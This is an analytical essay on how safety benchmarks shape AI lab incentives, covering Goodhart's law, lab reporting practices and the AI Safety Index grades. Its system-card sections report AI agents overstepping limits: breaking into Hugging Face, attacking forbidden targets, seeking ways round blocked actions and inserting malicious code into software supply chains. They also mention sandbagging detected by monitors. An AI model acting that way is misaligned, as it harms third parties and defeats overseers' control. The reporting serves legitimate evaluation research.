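If benchmark work and long-horizon research are each worth 1, the best reward for benchmark work is 0.5 when γ is 0.5, and 1.5 when γ is −0.5. If long-horizon research is worth more than twice as much as benchmark work and γ is 0.5, the best reward is negative, so the public would do better to discourage benchmark work. If the worker dislikes risk, measurement error moves the best reward closer to zero. People who agree about how well benchmarks measure safety may therefore still disagree about using them, because they disagree about how much long-horizon research is worth or whether benchmark work takes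 effort away from it.

An employer can also protect unmeasured work by reorganising jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. A laboratory could do something similar by giving long-horizon analysts their own staff and computing budget, and judging them by expert review. The arrangement would fail if executives moved those analysts to benchmark work whenever a score looked bad before a launch.

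### How a useful measure deteriorates

The discussion so far has assumed that the measure stays accurate and that the only problem is neglect of other work. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws concern cases where the measure itself becomes less accurate.

In the 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had followed incomes and prices most steadily. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 conference paper, describes Britain's troubled experience with the policy it adopted in 1971. Goodhart's law, as worded in Goodhart (2006), is that a steady statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His retrospective, *Goodhart's law* (2018), says that many such relationships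 had broken down by 1975, and that the worst breakdowns were in the measures countries had chosen as targets. He calls the law a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is easier to remember but makes a stronger claim than Goodhart's. He described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities, which for a safety benchmark are the score and the harm a model does in use. Suppose that among models nobody had trained for a particular test, those that refused more of its prompts also refused more dangerous requests from real users. A developer then trains a new model on prompts much like the test's. The new model's score is still a correct count of refusals on the test, but it may be a less reliable guide to how the model responds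 to real users. How much less reliable depends on how well the training carries over to requests that are worded differently, and it may carry over quite well.

In a 1970s paper on evaluating social programmes, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposes two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. He first limits the laws to the United States, although he thinks Soviet factories show the same problem, and he admits that most of his evidence is anecdotal.

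Donald Campbell's account of American policing shows how pressure to improve a measure can corrupt both the measure and the work it tracks. Some police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could do that by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the rate unreliable. They could also arrange a lighter sentence for a burglar who confessed to other unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed. These deals made the justice system worse. For AI models, leaked test questions in the training data would similarly make a benchmark score unreliable, while training a model to refuse anything that sounds alarming would make the product worse for users.

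Campbell's other cases resemble particular worries about benchmarks. A school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to its questions. Staff at an employment office, rated by the number of people they placed in work, concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The employment office is the closer parallel to neglect of long-horizon research, because nobody there falsified anything. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their targets were for total weight and the smallest when their targets were for the number of nails, so changing the measure replaced one distortion with another.

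Campbell still thought that achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence. An outside evaluator uncovered the cheating in Texarkana, and Campbell wanted institutions to make such scrutiny permanent. He also favoured using several imperfect measures at once, though he noted that another researcher doubted this would help. Hidden test prompts and independent testers follow the same approach in AI, and they should do more to prevent memorised answers than to discourage a preference for easy problems.

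### What outsiders can check

Signalling theory explains why outsiders would reward scores even if they knew about all these weaknesses. A company knows more than its customers about how safe its models are, and both careful and careless companies will claim to be careful. Customers can therefore learn which companies are careful only from actions that are harder or more expensive for a careless company than for a careful one.

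Suppose a good benchmark score brings in $4 million of business. A careful company can reach that score for $2 million because its models are already fairly safe, while a careless one would have to spend $6 million. Only the careful company will pursue the score, so customers can use it to tell the two apart. If the careless company finds that it can reach the same score for $3 million by training on prompts that resemble the test, both companies will get the score and customers can no longer distinguish them. If the score mainly reflects a model's general ability, as with the benchmarks that make safetywashing possible, it will separate rich companies from poor ones instead.

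A study of risks from future systems is a weak signal of how careful a company is. A careless company can write an impressive report at about the same cost as a careful one, and customers have no record of outcomes to check either report against, so they would be sensible to discount both. Measurable work can therefore earn a company more than such studies, even if everyone involved is honest and no one thinks measurable work matters more.

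Rankings of American law schools show how strongly institutions can respond to this kind of attention. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks the schools by combining several figures, such as new students' test scores. In *Do Rankings Matter?*, Sauder and Lancaster found that a school's rank affected both students' applications and the school's own admissions decisions. For some schools the ranking became self-fulfilling, because a better rank attracted stronger students, who in turn raised the rank.

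In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) studied how law schools responded to the U.S. News rankings. They use "reactivity" to mean that people change their behaviour because they are being measured. Schools worked out which components of the ranking they could most easily influence, and set targets for the test scores and grades of new students. Some moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores and spent more on brochures for the academics whose opinions the magazine surveyed. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, because the magazine left part-time students out of its calculation.

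Some of these responses were worse than others. Scholarships for high scorers changed who could afford to attend, for better or worse, while reclassifying students did little except improve the school's rank. An AI company with a poor safety score has a similar range of options, from fixing the dangerous behaviour to choosing more favourable test settings. The law-school research makes it plausible that companies will use all of them, but safety scores may matter less to an AI company's income and standing than rank did to a law school's.

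### The case for encouraging benchmarks

Supporters of safety benchmarks often worry that there are too few good ones. Without a shared test, two groups working on honesty can define it differently and both report success, and a laboratory can't tell which method deserves more staff. A benchmark makes the methods comparable and can also show that neither group has made progress. Designing one forces researchers to decide, for instance, what distinguishes a model that lies from one that is mistaken. Supporters therefore regard part of this design work as research on the problem itself rather than a distraction from it.

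Benchmarks can also change who works on safety. Machine-learning researchers build careers partly by beating the best published result on a well-known test. A graduate student who picks a safety problem without such a test takes a risk, since reviewers may not recognise progress on it. A good benchmark lets people with little interest in debates about catastrophe contribute, including researchers in China and elsewhere who may find a technical contest easier to join than a political discussion. If these people would otherwise have worked on making models more capable, their safety work takes nobody away from long-horizon analysis. The two-task model leaves out this possibility because it has no third task for people to come from.

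Shared safety tests also give outsiders something to compare with an auditor's verdict. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its procedures has a lot of discretion, and may be incompetent or depend on the company for future business. Auditors who compete for clients may relax their standards. Test scores from several companies also help a regulator see what level of safety developers can already achieve, which makes it harder for any of them to claim that level is impossible.

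Competition over safety scores can reduce real harm. In Finland, a construction employers' association ran a voluntary contest in which inspectors visited building sites without notice and scored their safety. More than 70% of sites took part, and the contest is estimated to have prevented about 4,000 accidents and three deaths a year. But the inspectors saw the actual workplace on an ordinary day, whereas a fixed list of prompts does not show how an AI model behaves in ordinary use. Accident records also made it possible to check whether the scores reflected actual safety.

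On this view, good benchmarks are unlikely to appear on their own, because a company interested only in sales would prefer weak tests or none. But most companies have mixed motives, and will invest more in safety if the public comes to see it as part of what makes a model impressive. Tests by academics or by several laboratories together would also be more credible than one company's test, which rivals could dismiss as favouring that company's models.

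Safety benchmarks have serious drawbacks. They go out of date, which could be dangerous for honesty tests, because a test that catches only obvious lies may favour models that hide their dishonesty better. Regular updates would help, but they make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. Some tests could speed up general capability research, and a dataset that separates honest from dishonest answers could help somebody train a more dishonest model. Benchmark designers should also make modest claims and name a test after the property it measures, such as honesty or robustness, instead of calling it a test of "safety". HELM Safety, SimpleSafetyTests and SafetyBench all have "safety" in their names.

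Supporters also accept much of the concern that benchmarks tilt safety work toward current problems. Tests for future systems are the hardest to design because nobody yet knows which behaviours will matter most, and a laboratory can more easily spend the same money on familiar problems such as toxic language and discrimination. Laboratories competing on safety may therefore concentrate on current problems unless someone outside the companies pays for tests of future systems.

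Some supporters would accept even that, because they think a bad benchmark is better than none. They expect critics to expose a flawed test before it has much influence, and they think even a misdirected contest brings people, money and a safety culture into the companies. The first belief seems too hopeful, because if every large company does well on a flawed test, none of them has a reason to abandon it. The second amounts to assuming that γ is negative or close to zero. That could be right, but people who worry about displacement doubt it.

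### Where a laboratory differs from a school or an employee

An AI company can often choose which safety tests to run and which results to publish, whereas a teacher doesn't set the exam and a law school can't choose the magazine's formula. This choice weakens the link between effort and reward that the two-task model depends on. Suppose a company runs five equally relevant tests, and its results vary independently around the same true level of safety. On average, the best result will be about 1.2 standard deviations above that level. A company that publishes only its best result can therefore look safer without moving any researchers to benchmark work, so selective publication may reduce displacement while making the scores less informative.

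Laboratories can also draw effort to neglected safety work by creating benchmarks for it. A laboratory that has studied a severe risk for years can turn part of that study into a public benchmark and challenge its competitors to match its score. Work on that risk then brings a reward that it could not bring before. However, a company would probably do this most readily where it already expects to win, and some long-horizon questions may never fit into a test.

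In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a single employer sets the reward with the whole job in mind. The reward for a laboratory's safety score comes from customers, journalists, investors and possible recruits, who act separately and may never think about the work that the score leaves out. Executives see much more than the public does and can decide how far outside pressure reaches their staff. They could tell customers about a leaderboard and still judge researchers on other grounds. But Goodhart notes that central bankers who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation that lets them claim success. An executive who has promised a safe model could be tempted in the same way.

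Rankings and scores also create different pressures. Law schools keep competing because only one can be first, whereas every company can score close to 100% on a benchmark. By late 2025, the leading models had nearly done so on four of the five HELM Safety tests. In the incentive model, companies are motivated by the reward for further improvement, which becomes small when little improvement is possible. Companies may still announce their results on a test they all pass, but the test may have almost no effect on what their researchers work on.

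Ownership also affects how strong an incentive can safely be. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of what they sell. The franchisee can safely have the stronger incentive because she also loses money if the restaurant declines in the long run. An AI company similarly bears the damage to its own reputation. But most of the damage from a severe accident would fall on other people, and the company's share may be too small to offset the rewards for a good score.

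## Which safety results laboratories publish

Except where the law requires publication, an AI company decides which safety scores to put in a system card. Companies report results on a common set of tests for general ability, but hardly any safety tests are used across companies.

### The AI Index tables

For the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI recorded which benchmark results seven developers had reported for a leading model, in most cases one from late 2025. One table covers nine tests of general ability, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA, AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). The other covers nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour:

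| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| BBQ | Whether a model falls back on social stereotypes |
| HarmBench | Whether a model refuses harmful requests under pressure |
| StrongREJECT | How much useful help a jailbreak gets out of a model |
| Toxic WildChat | How a model handles toxic messages from real chatbot users |
| SimpleQA | Whether a model answers short factual questions correctly |
| Cybench | Whether a model can solve hacking-competition tasks |
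| WMDP | Knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks |
| MakeMePay | Whether a model can talk another model into giving it money |
| MakeMeSay | Whether a model can trick another model into saying a codeword |

On the last four, a high score is a warning about what the model can do.

Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results in the ability table and 5 of the 63 in the safety table. Three of the five safety results were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one was for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and one was for Mistral 3 Large. The GPT-5.2 result was for StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported. Google had reported results for Gemini 3 on eight of the nine ability tests and none of the safety tests. xAI had reported no results for Grok 4.1 in either table, so its lack of reporting was not specific to safety.

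The design of the tables probably exaggerates the contrast a little. In the ability table, a result on either MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, fills the same cell. The safety table doesn't count successors this way, and its tests date mostly from 2024, with BBQ going back to 2021. A company that had replaced HarmBench with a harder jailbreak test would still have an empty cell for HarmBench.

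### What a newer system card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied the company's most capable released model in September 2026. The count below covers the chapters on the model's answers to sensitive requests, resistance to attack, health advice, factual errors and alignment. It leaves out dangerous capabilities and the chapter on whether people can monitor the model. Each headed section that presents a new test counts once, however many scores it contains. Sections that re-analyse an earlier test do not count. "Outside" means another organisation carried out the test, and "public" means others can obtain the test items.

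| Kind of test | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 16 | Difficult conversations from real use, jailbreaks, safety for users under 18 |
| Public benchmark | 1 | HealthBench |
| Public benchmark that OpenAI altered | 1 | ExploitGym |
| Outside | 3 | Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |

Counting each test separately would change the totals, since one headed part can contain several tests, but most would still be private. OpenAI's HealthBench measures the quality of health advice as well as its safety. None of the nine benchmarks in the AI Index table is among the 21 tests. For jailbreaks, OpenAI had reported StrongREJECT results for GPT-5.2. The card instead reports one test with a fixed set of attacks written by OpenAI's own attacker models and another in which the attacker adapts over several messages.

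WMDP appears in the chapter on monitoring, where OpenAI used it for an unusual purpose, to test whether a monitoring system would detect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra to underperform, which lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. Anyone updating the AI Index table would have to decide whether that counts as reporting WMDP.

The biology tests follow a similar pattern. OpenAI uses four to judge whether a model could meaningfully help a novice with a known severe threat. One adapts a public benchmark, ProtocolQA, by making its multiple-choice questions open-ended. Another uses questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and a third is an unpublished set that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

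OpenAI reported much the same types of tests for GPT-5.5 Instant as for Astra. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) again includes HealthBench alongside OpenAI's own tests with difficult prompts, jailbreaks and simulated mental-health conversations.

Other developers arrange their documents differently, so these proportions may not hold for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, safe behaviour as an agent and alignment. In September 2026, Anthropic named ExploitBench and ExploitGym among the cybersecurity tests for its newest Claude models. OpenAI also uses ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, so the two companies share at least one newer test, although it measures hacking ability. Google DeepMind publishes a card for each model, including Gemini 4 Argon, its newest flagship, but the cards only summarise the results of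 its frontier safety tests. The full results are in separate reports, so a count based on a card alone would miss some of them.

### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI has also published safety scores on a web page, the *Safety evaluations hub*, where readers can compare its models. The tests measure whether a model produces content that OpenAI's policies forbid, whether jailbreaks work on it, how often it makes factual errors, and whether it follows the right instructions when OpenAI, a developer and a user give conflicting ones. According to a third-party guide, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, the jailbreak results include StrongREJECT and the factual results use SimpleQA. Both are public benchmarks on the AI Index's list.

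OpenAI launched the page in May 2025 and promised to update it on an "ongoing basis" and with "major model updates" (Wiggers, 2025, *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*). The promise includes no fixed schedule, and OpenAI decides which updates are major. OpenAI has since directed readers of its safety page to a separate "deployment safety hub", which holds the system cards.

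The original hub has no tests of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also includes no other company's models, so a reader can see whether OpenAI has improved but not whether it is ahead of anyone else. Its four categories do not cover how a model behaves when it carries out long tasks with software tools, a subject that takes up much of the Astra card.

### Why the cells are empty

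Stanford HAI warns that a missing benchmark result does not mean a company did no testing. A company may leave out a public benchmark, for example, because it prefers private tests that fit its risks, because the public test is saturated or outdated, or because the result would look bad or mislead readers.

The Astra card gives a good example of a private test designed around a specific risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then selected some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and added a second target nearby that was easier to attack but off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result is only weak evidence about other tasks. Still, none of the nine benchmarks in the AI Index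 table tests for this behaviour, which the break-in had given OpenAI an urgent reason to measure.

A company with few public benchmark scores may still have done a lot of other testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with at least ten biological and chemical tests for Claude 4 Opus and lists none for DeepSeek's R1. Two companies can therefore have similar gaps in a table of public benchmarks even if one reports extensive private testing and the other reports none.

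A preference for private tests only partly explains which safety results laboratories publish. A company that trusts its own jailbreak test could also run HarmBench, at little cost compared with training the model, and publish both results.

Saturation might explain why a laboratory leaves out public safety benchmarks, since most recent models average at least 0.90 on HELM Safety, according to Stanford HAI. But private tests become saturated too. OpenAI gives saturation as its reason for dropping two of its own older tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document are meant to hijack an agent. One of the tests it kept is also saturated, as Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. A company that regularly replaces its private tests could also report new public ones.

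Companies sometimes keep publishing results on benchmarks that are saturated or nearly so. Developers still report MMLU or its successors. OpenAI included HealthBench scores in the Astra card for completeness, although it thinks the benchmark is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise.

All six companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison did well on BBQ, yet nearly all left it out of their published results, so a wish to conceal poor scores probably doesn't explain the omission. That motive is more plausible for HarmBench, where Grok-4's low score gave xAI a reason not to advertise its result. But xAI also left the whole ability table blank for Grok 4.1, so the missing HarmBench score is weak evidence of concealment.

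OpenAI does publish unfavourable results. In low-stakes tests where Astra met a warning or a blocked action, it looked for a way round the restriction in 19% of attempts. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Astra attacked the software supply chain outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 runs. The attacks included inserting malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra carried out such attacks in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI also admits that Astra's written reasoning is less useful than its predecessor's for detecting misbehaviour.

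However, almost all the comparisons in these chapters are with OpenAI's earlier models. A company can publish many faults of this kind without showing that a competitor does better. Comparisons over time are also limited, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test sets, and it warns that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes several ways companies can report selectively. A company may publish results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which hides what the model might do after a jailbreak. The paper's examples of companies trying several model variants to do well on one benchmark, or comparing themselves with rivals' outdated scores, come from tests of general ability. The paper treats the same behaviour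 in safety reporting as a future possibility, so it is too early to assume that it explains the empty cells.

Some companies also disclose that they ran a test but withhold the result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150-page system card, but complained that both documents mentioned tests without giving the results. Withholding results can be reasonable for a test about weapons, but publishing no safety report at all is harder to defend. Fortune reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without one because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

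Companies also have an honest reason to avoid shared benchmarks, since the scores can be hard to compare. HealthBench rewards long answers, so OpenAI deducts points for length. With this adjustment, Astra scores 58.3, the highest of the five OpenAI models in the card. Without it, Astra scores 56.9, behind GPT-5.5 (58.4) and GPT-5.6 Terra (58.7). OpenAI published both sets of scores. If one company published only adjusted scores and another only unadjusted scores, comparing them would be misleading.

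*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is common. It covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to safety. Where several organisations had reported results on the same measure, the figures differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Results reported by several organisations are a small and perhaps unusual part of the data, because only one organisation had reported anything for 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark.

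OpenAI and Anthropic's preference for tests that fit their own risks explains most of what they publish, and comparability gives them a further excuse to leave out public tests. This explanation is harder to apply to Google and DeepSeek, which reported eight and six of the ability tests respectively, so neither has a general objection to shared benchmarks. Outsiders would have to run the missing tests themselves to tell whether such companies are hiding poor scores.

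### What sparse reporting implies for influence

A company has little reason to improve a score that it never plans to publish, unless somebody else will publish it or the company finds the test useful. The nearly empty table is therefore good evidence against the idea that laboratories try to raise their scores on these nine benchmarks to make their system cards look better. It is weaker evidence about other forms of influence, because outsiders can run a test without the company's help, as MLCommons does for AILuminate, and a private jailbreak test may be based on a public one that the company has stopped reporting.

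OpenAI provides some evidence that public benchmarks influence its priorities. It describes the results on its Safety Evaluations Hub, which include scores on the public benchmarks StrongREJECT and SimpleQA, as "one part" of its internal decisions about model safety. But that description also covers the hub's private tests, and OpenAI gives no example of a decision that a public score changed.

The Astra card contains clearer signs of what OpenAI responds to. OpenAI built its main set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which its existing models gave less than ideal answers, and it tests factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged as wrong. The test with the forbidden target came directly from the Hugging Face break-in. Complaints and accidents seem to have shaped all these tests, which is consistent with what benchmark builders in industry told Li and colleagues.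 However, a company writes a system card to explain its own work, and is unlikely to admit there that it chose a project to improve its ranking.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way of getting comparable results, by testing each other's models. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the weaknesses Anthropic had found in its models "generally align with our own active research priorities". If that is accurate, Anthropic's findings confirmed OpenAI's plans rather than changing them, though a company that wanted to avoid looking surprised would say the same thing.

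Users don't seem to demand much detail either, at least for models that anyone can download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these cards, 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but the fields often contained only general warnings with no test procedure. The amount of information in a card depended on the developer and had almost no relation to the number of downloads, so developers could not expect to gain users by publishing careful safety results.

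A laboratory can still favour safety problems that produce a clear score, even if the score is private. If it does, neither more public reporting nor fewer public benchmarks would correct the bias.

### Transparency scores and reporting standards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a research project that scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. It seems to show a sharp decline since 2024. According to Stanford HAI, the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

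The group of companies in the index changed from year to year. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025, and all four scored below the average. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 18-point fall. The 2025 edition also added indicators on subjects such as data acquisition and monitoring, and some companies from 2024 were absent. The remaining nine points could reflect those changes, greater secrecy, or both. The averages therefore don't show that any particular laboratory became less open. They are also a poor guide to safety reporting, because the index covers many other subjects, including training data and computing power, and companies scored lowest on disclosing how they build their models.

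STREAM is much narrower and covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote it, think it could easily extend to cyberattacks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they wanted to help developers report tests clearly and let outsiders judge the reports. A company that followed STREAM would explain which threat a test relates to and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It would give a sample question, the number of questions, the grading method, the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test. It would also report the uncertainty in the score, and either give a human result for comparison or explain why it had none.

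OpenAI already does some of this for the SecureBio virology test in the Astra card. It gives the number of questions (322) and explains that a reply earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no wrong one. The threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct to avoid underestimating its capability.

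The most demanding parts of STREAM concern how a company interprets its results. The company should report what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it decided this in advance, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether the staff disagreed about what the results meant. These answers would reveal more about a laboratory's priorities than another score would. If a detail would help somebody build a weapon, the company could leave it out, show it to an independent body, and include that body's statement in the report.

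STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, so a company could follow it carefully when reporting a poor test. It also does not require companies to use the same tests. Widespread adoption would make private results easier to check, but it would not fill the gaps in the AI Index table.

Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, address comparison more directly by combining a description of each benchmark, the settings of each test run and information about the model into one record. The information comes mostly from public sources. Each score is labelled with the benchmark, the part of it that was tested and the scoring rule, so that readers don't mistake a result on one part for a result on the whole benchmark. The record also flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score and whether two results are comparable.

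The system is voluntary and accepts partial records, which should make it easier to adopt but gives it little power over a company that publishes nothing. Of the results in the collection, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the run, such as the limit on answer length. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers had supplied none.

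## How public grades and leaderboards put pressure on companies

Outsiders can run public safety benchmarks and rank models, so they may publish a company's result even if the company leaves the test out of its system card. Some also publish a safety index, which grades a whole company by combining benchmark scores with judgements of its policies and conduct. Companies can ignore both rankings and indexes, so the pressure depends on who reads them and what a company would have to do to improve its position.

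### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave the companies letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averages the grades in each domain, counting an A as 4.0 points and an F as 0, then averages the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

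Four of the nine indicators in the current-harms domain are public benchmarks or collections of them. One is HELM Safety. Another is AIR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses requests in 314 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on subjects from truthfulness to privacy. The last is a set of six tests from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Outsiders can't work out how much these benchmarks count toward the overall grade, because reviewers weigh the indicators as they like and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. If every indicator in a domain counted equally, the benchmarks would make up four-ninths of one-sixth of the overall grade, or about 7%.

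The table shows the overall results beside two of the benchmark averages, which run from 0 to 1. The institute had no benchmark results for Meta's model.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Overall score | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
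| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | – | – |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires. Comparisons with the winter edition also need care, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use of AI, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Either change could lower a company's grade even if the company had done nothing differently.

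Alibaba had the best HELM Safety average but came sixth overall. Z.ai, another Chinese company, had the best AIR-Bench average but came fifth. High benchmark scores evidently aren't enough to earn a good overall grade, though they may still help a company near the bottom.

### What a higher benchmark score would earn

In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute rewards benchmark scores. It lists Alibaba's "stronger-than-expected benchmark performance" among the company's achievements and advises Mistral to improve its weak results. That advice appears on the index's web page under a heading about how companies can raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort", so the institute is openly trying to change what companies do.

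If Mistral followed the advice and raised all four benchmark indicators from an F to an A, its overall score would rise by about 0.3, from 0.33 to 0.63, assuming equal weights. That is still an F. On the same assumption, two indicators that measure how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public and how good the policy is would carry about 8% of the overall grade, slightly more than all four benchmarks together. A company can probably rewrite a policy faster than it can retrain a model, so in theory the index gives companies more reason to publish documents than to raise benchmark scores. The existential-safety domain, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, carries a sixth of the grade, more than twice the weight of the benchmarks.

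Among the weaker companies, the grade for current harms can still decide the ranking. Alibaba received a C- in that domain (at least 1.7) and xAI an F (below 0.7). Divided by six, this gap adds between 0.17 and 0.33 to Alibaba's overall score relative to xAI's, and Alibaba's total lead was 0.22. The benchmarks explain only part of the gap in grades, because reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

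So little separates these companies that mistakes in the benchmark tables could matter, and the tables that reviewers received contain some odd figures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, the social-bias test in HELM Safety. Its HELM Safety average of 0.87 covers only the other four tests, and would be 0.70 with the zero included. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on BBQ, and its average of 0.67 includes that score. If BBQ were left out, as it was for Google, Mistral's average would be about 0.80. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 0.33. Scores of 0.00 and 0.14 may therefore reflect answers in a format that the automatic grader did not recognise, rather than prejudice. Google's AIR-Bench average, 0.77, is also lower than all four of the category scores beneath it, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. Reviewers may have noticed these problems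 and discounted the figures, but a customer who sees only a letter grade cannot do the same.

Missing scores can also make a company's results look better than they should. Alibaba has no score on the Center for AI Safety's test of whether attackers can make an AI agent misbehave, so its average covers only the other five tests. Z.ai's model scored 75.8 on the agent test and DeepSeek's scored 90.9, where lower is better. On another of the center's tests, Alibaba's model apparently refused almost none of the hazardous virology questions, despite scoring 0.98 on HELM Safety.

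### What the institute concedes

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its benchmarks are narrow. It advises readers to treat benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", because many real harms, such as suicides after long conversations with a chatbot, are hard to measure or to compare across companies. One reviewer equated passing these tests with "basic functionality". The institute chose the Center for AI Safety's tests partly because, by Ren and colleagues' measure, scores on them do not automatically improve as models become more capable. This choice reduces the risk of safetywashing but leaves the gaps in coverage.

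A more basic problem is that the institute relies mostly on public information and has to assume official reports are truthful. It often can't tell whether a company has a poor safety practice or has failed to describe a good one. It also says that its focus on documented practices may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. A company with frank internal arguments and few published policies could therefore receive a worse grade than one with many published policies and little internal debate. Two indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with its aims. One gives credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

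Mistral, which the institute graded for the first time, said that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to a report from the news agency AFP carried by NDTV. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection has some merit for the indicator on whether customers can remove safeguards, since a company that has published a model's weights can't stop them. But openness helps on the privacy indicator, which gives credit if users can run a model on their own computers. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral scored 0.40 on AIR-Bench when Z.ai, which also publishes the weights of its best model, scored 0.94. And it doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral many times and that it never answered the survey.

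### What companies changed between editions

Survey answers are the most direct sign that companies care about the grade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered in 2026, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI had not answered since the first edition. Answering can help a company's grade. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its arrangements in the survey and received 5.6 out of 10 for their quality. Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish their policies, received 5.7 and 5.4. Five companies apparently thought the grade was worth some staff time, which is a real but small influence. xAI's silence may mean that a company with a bad grade soon stops cooperating, or only that nobody there had time to answer.

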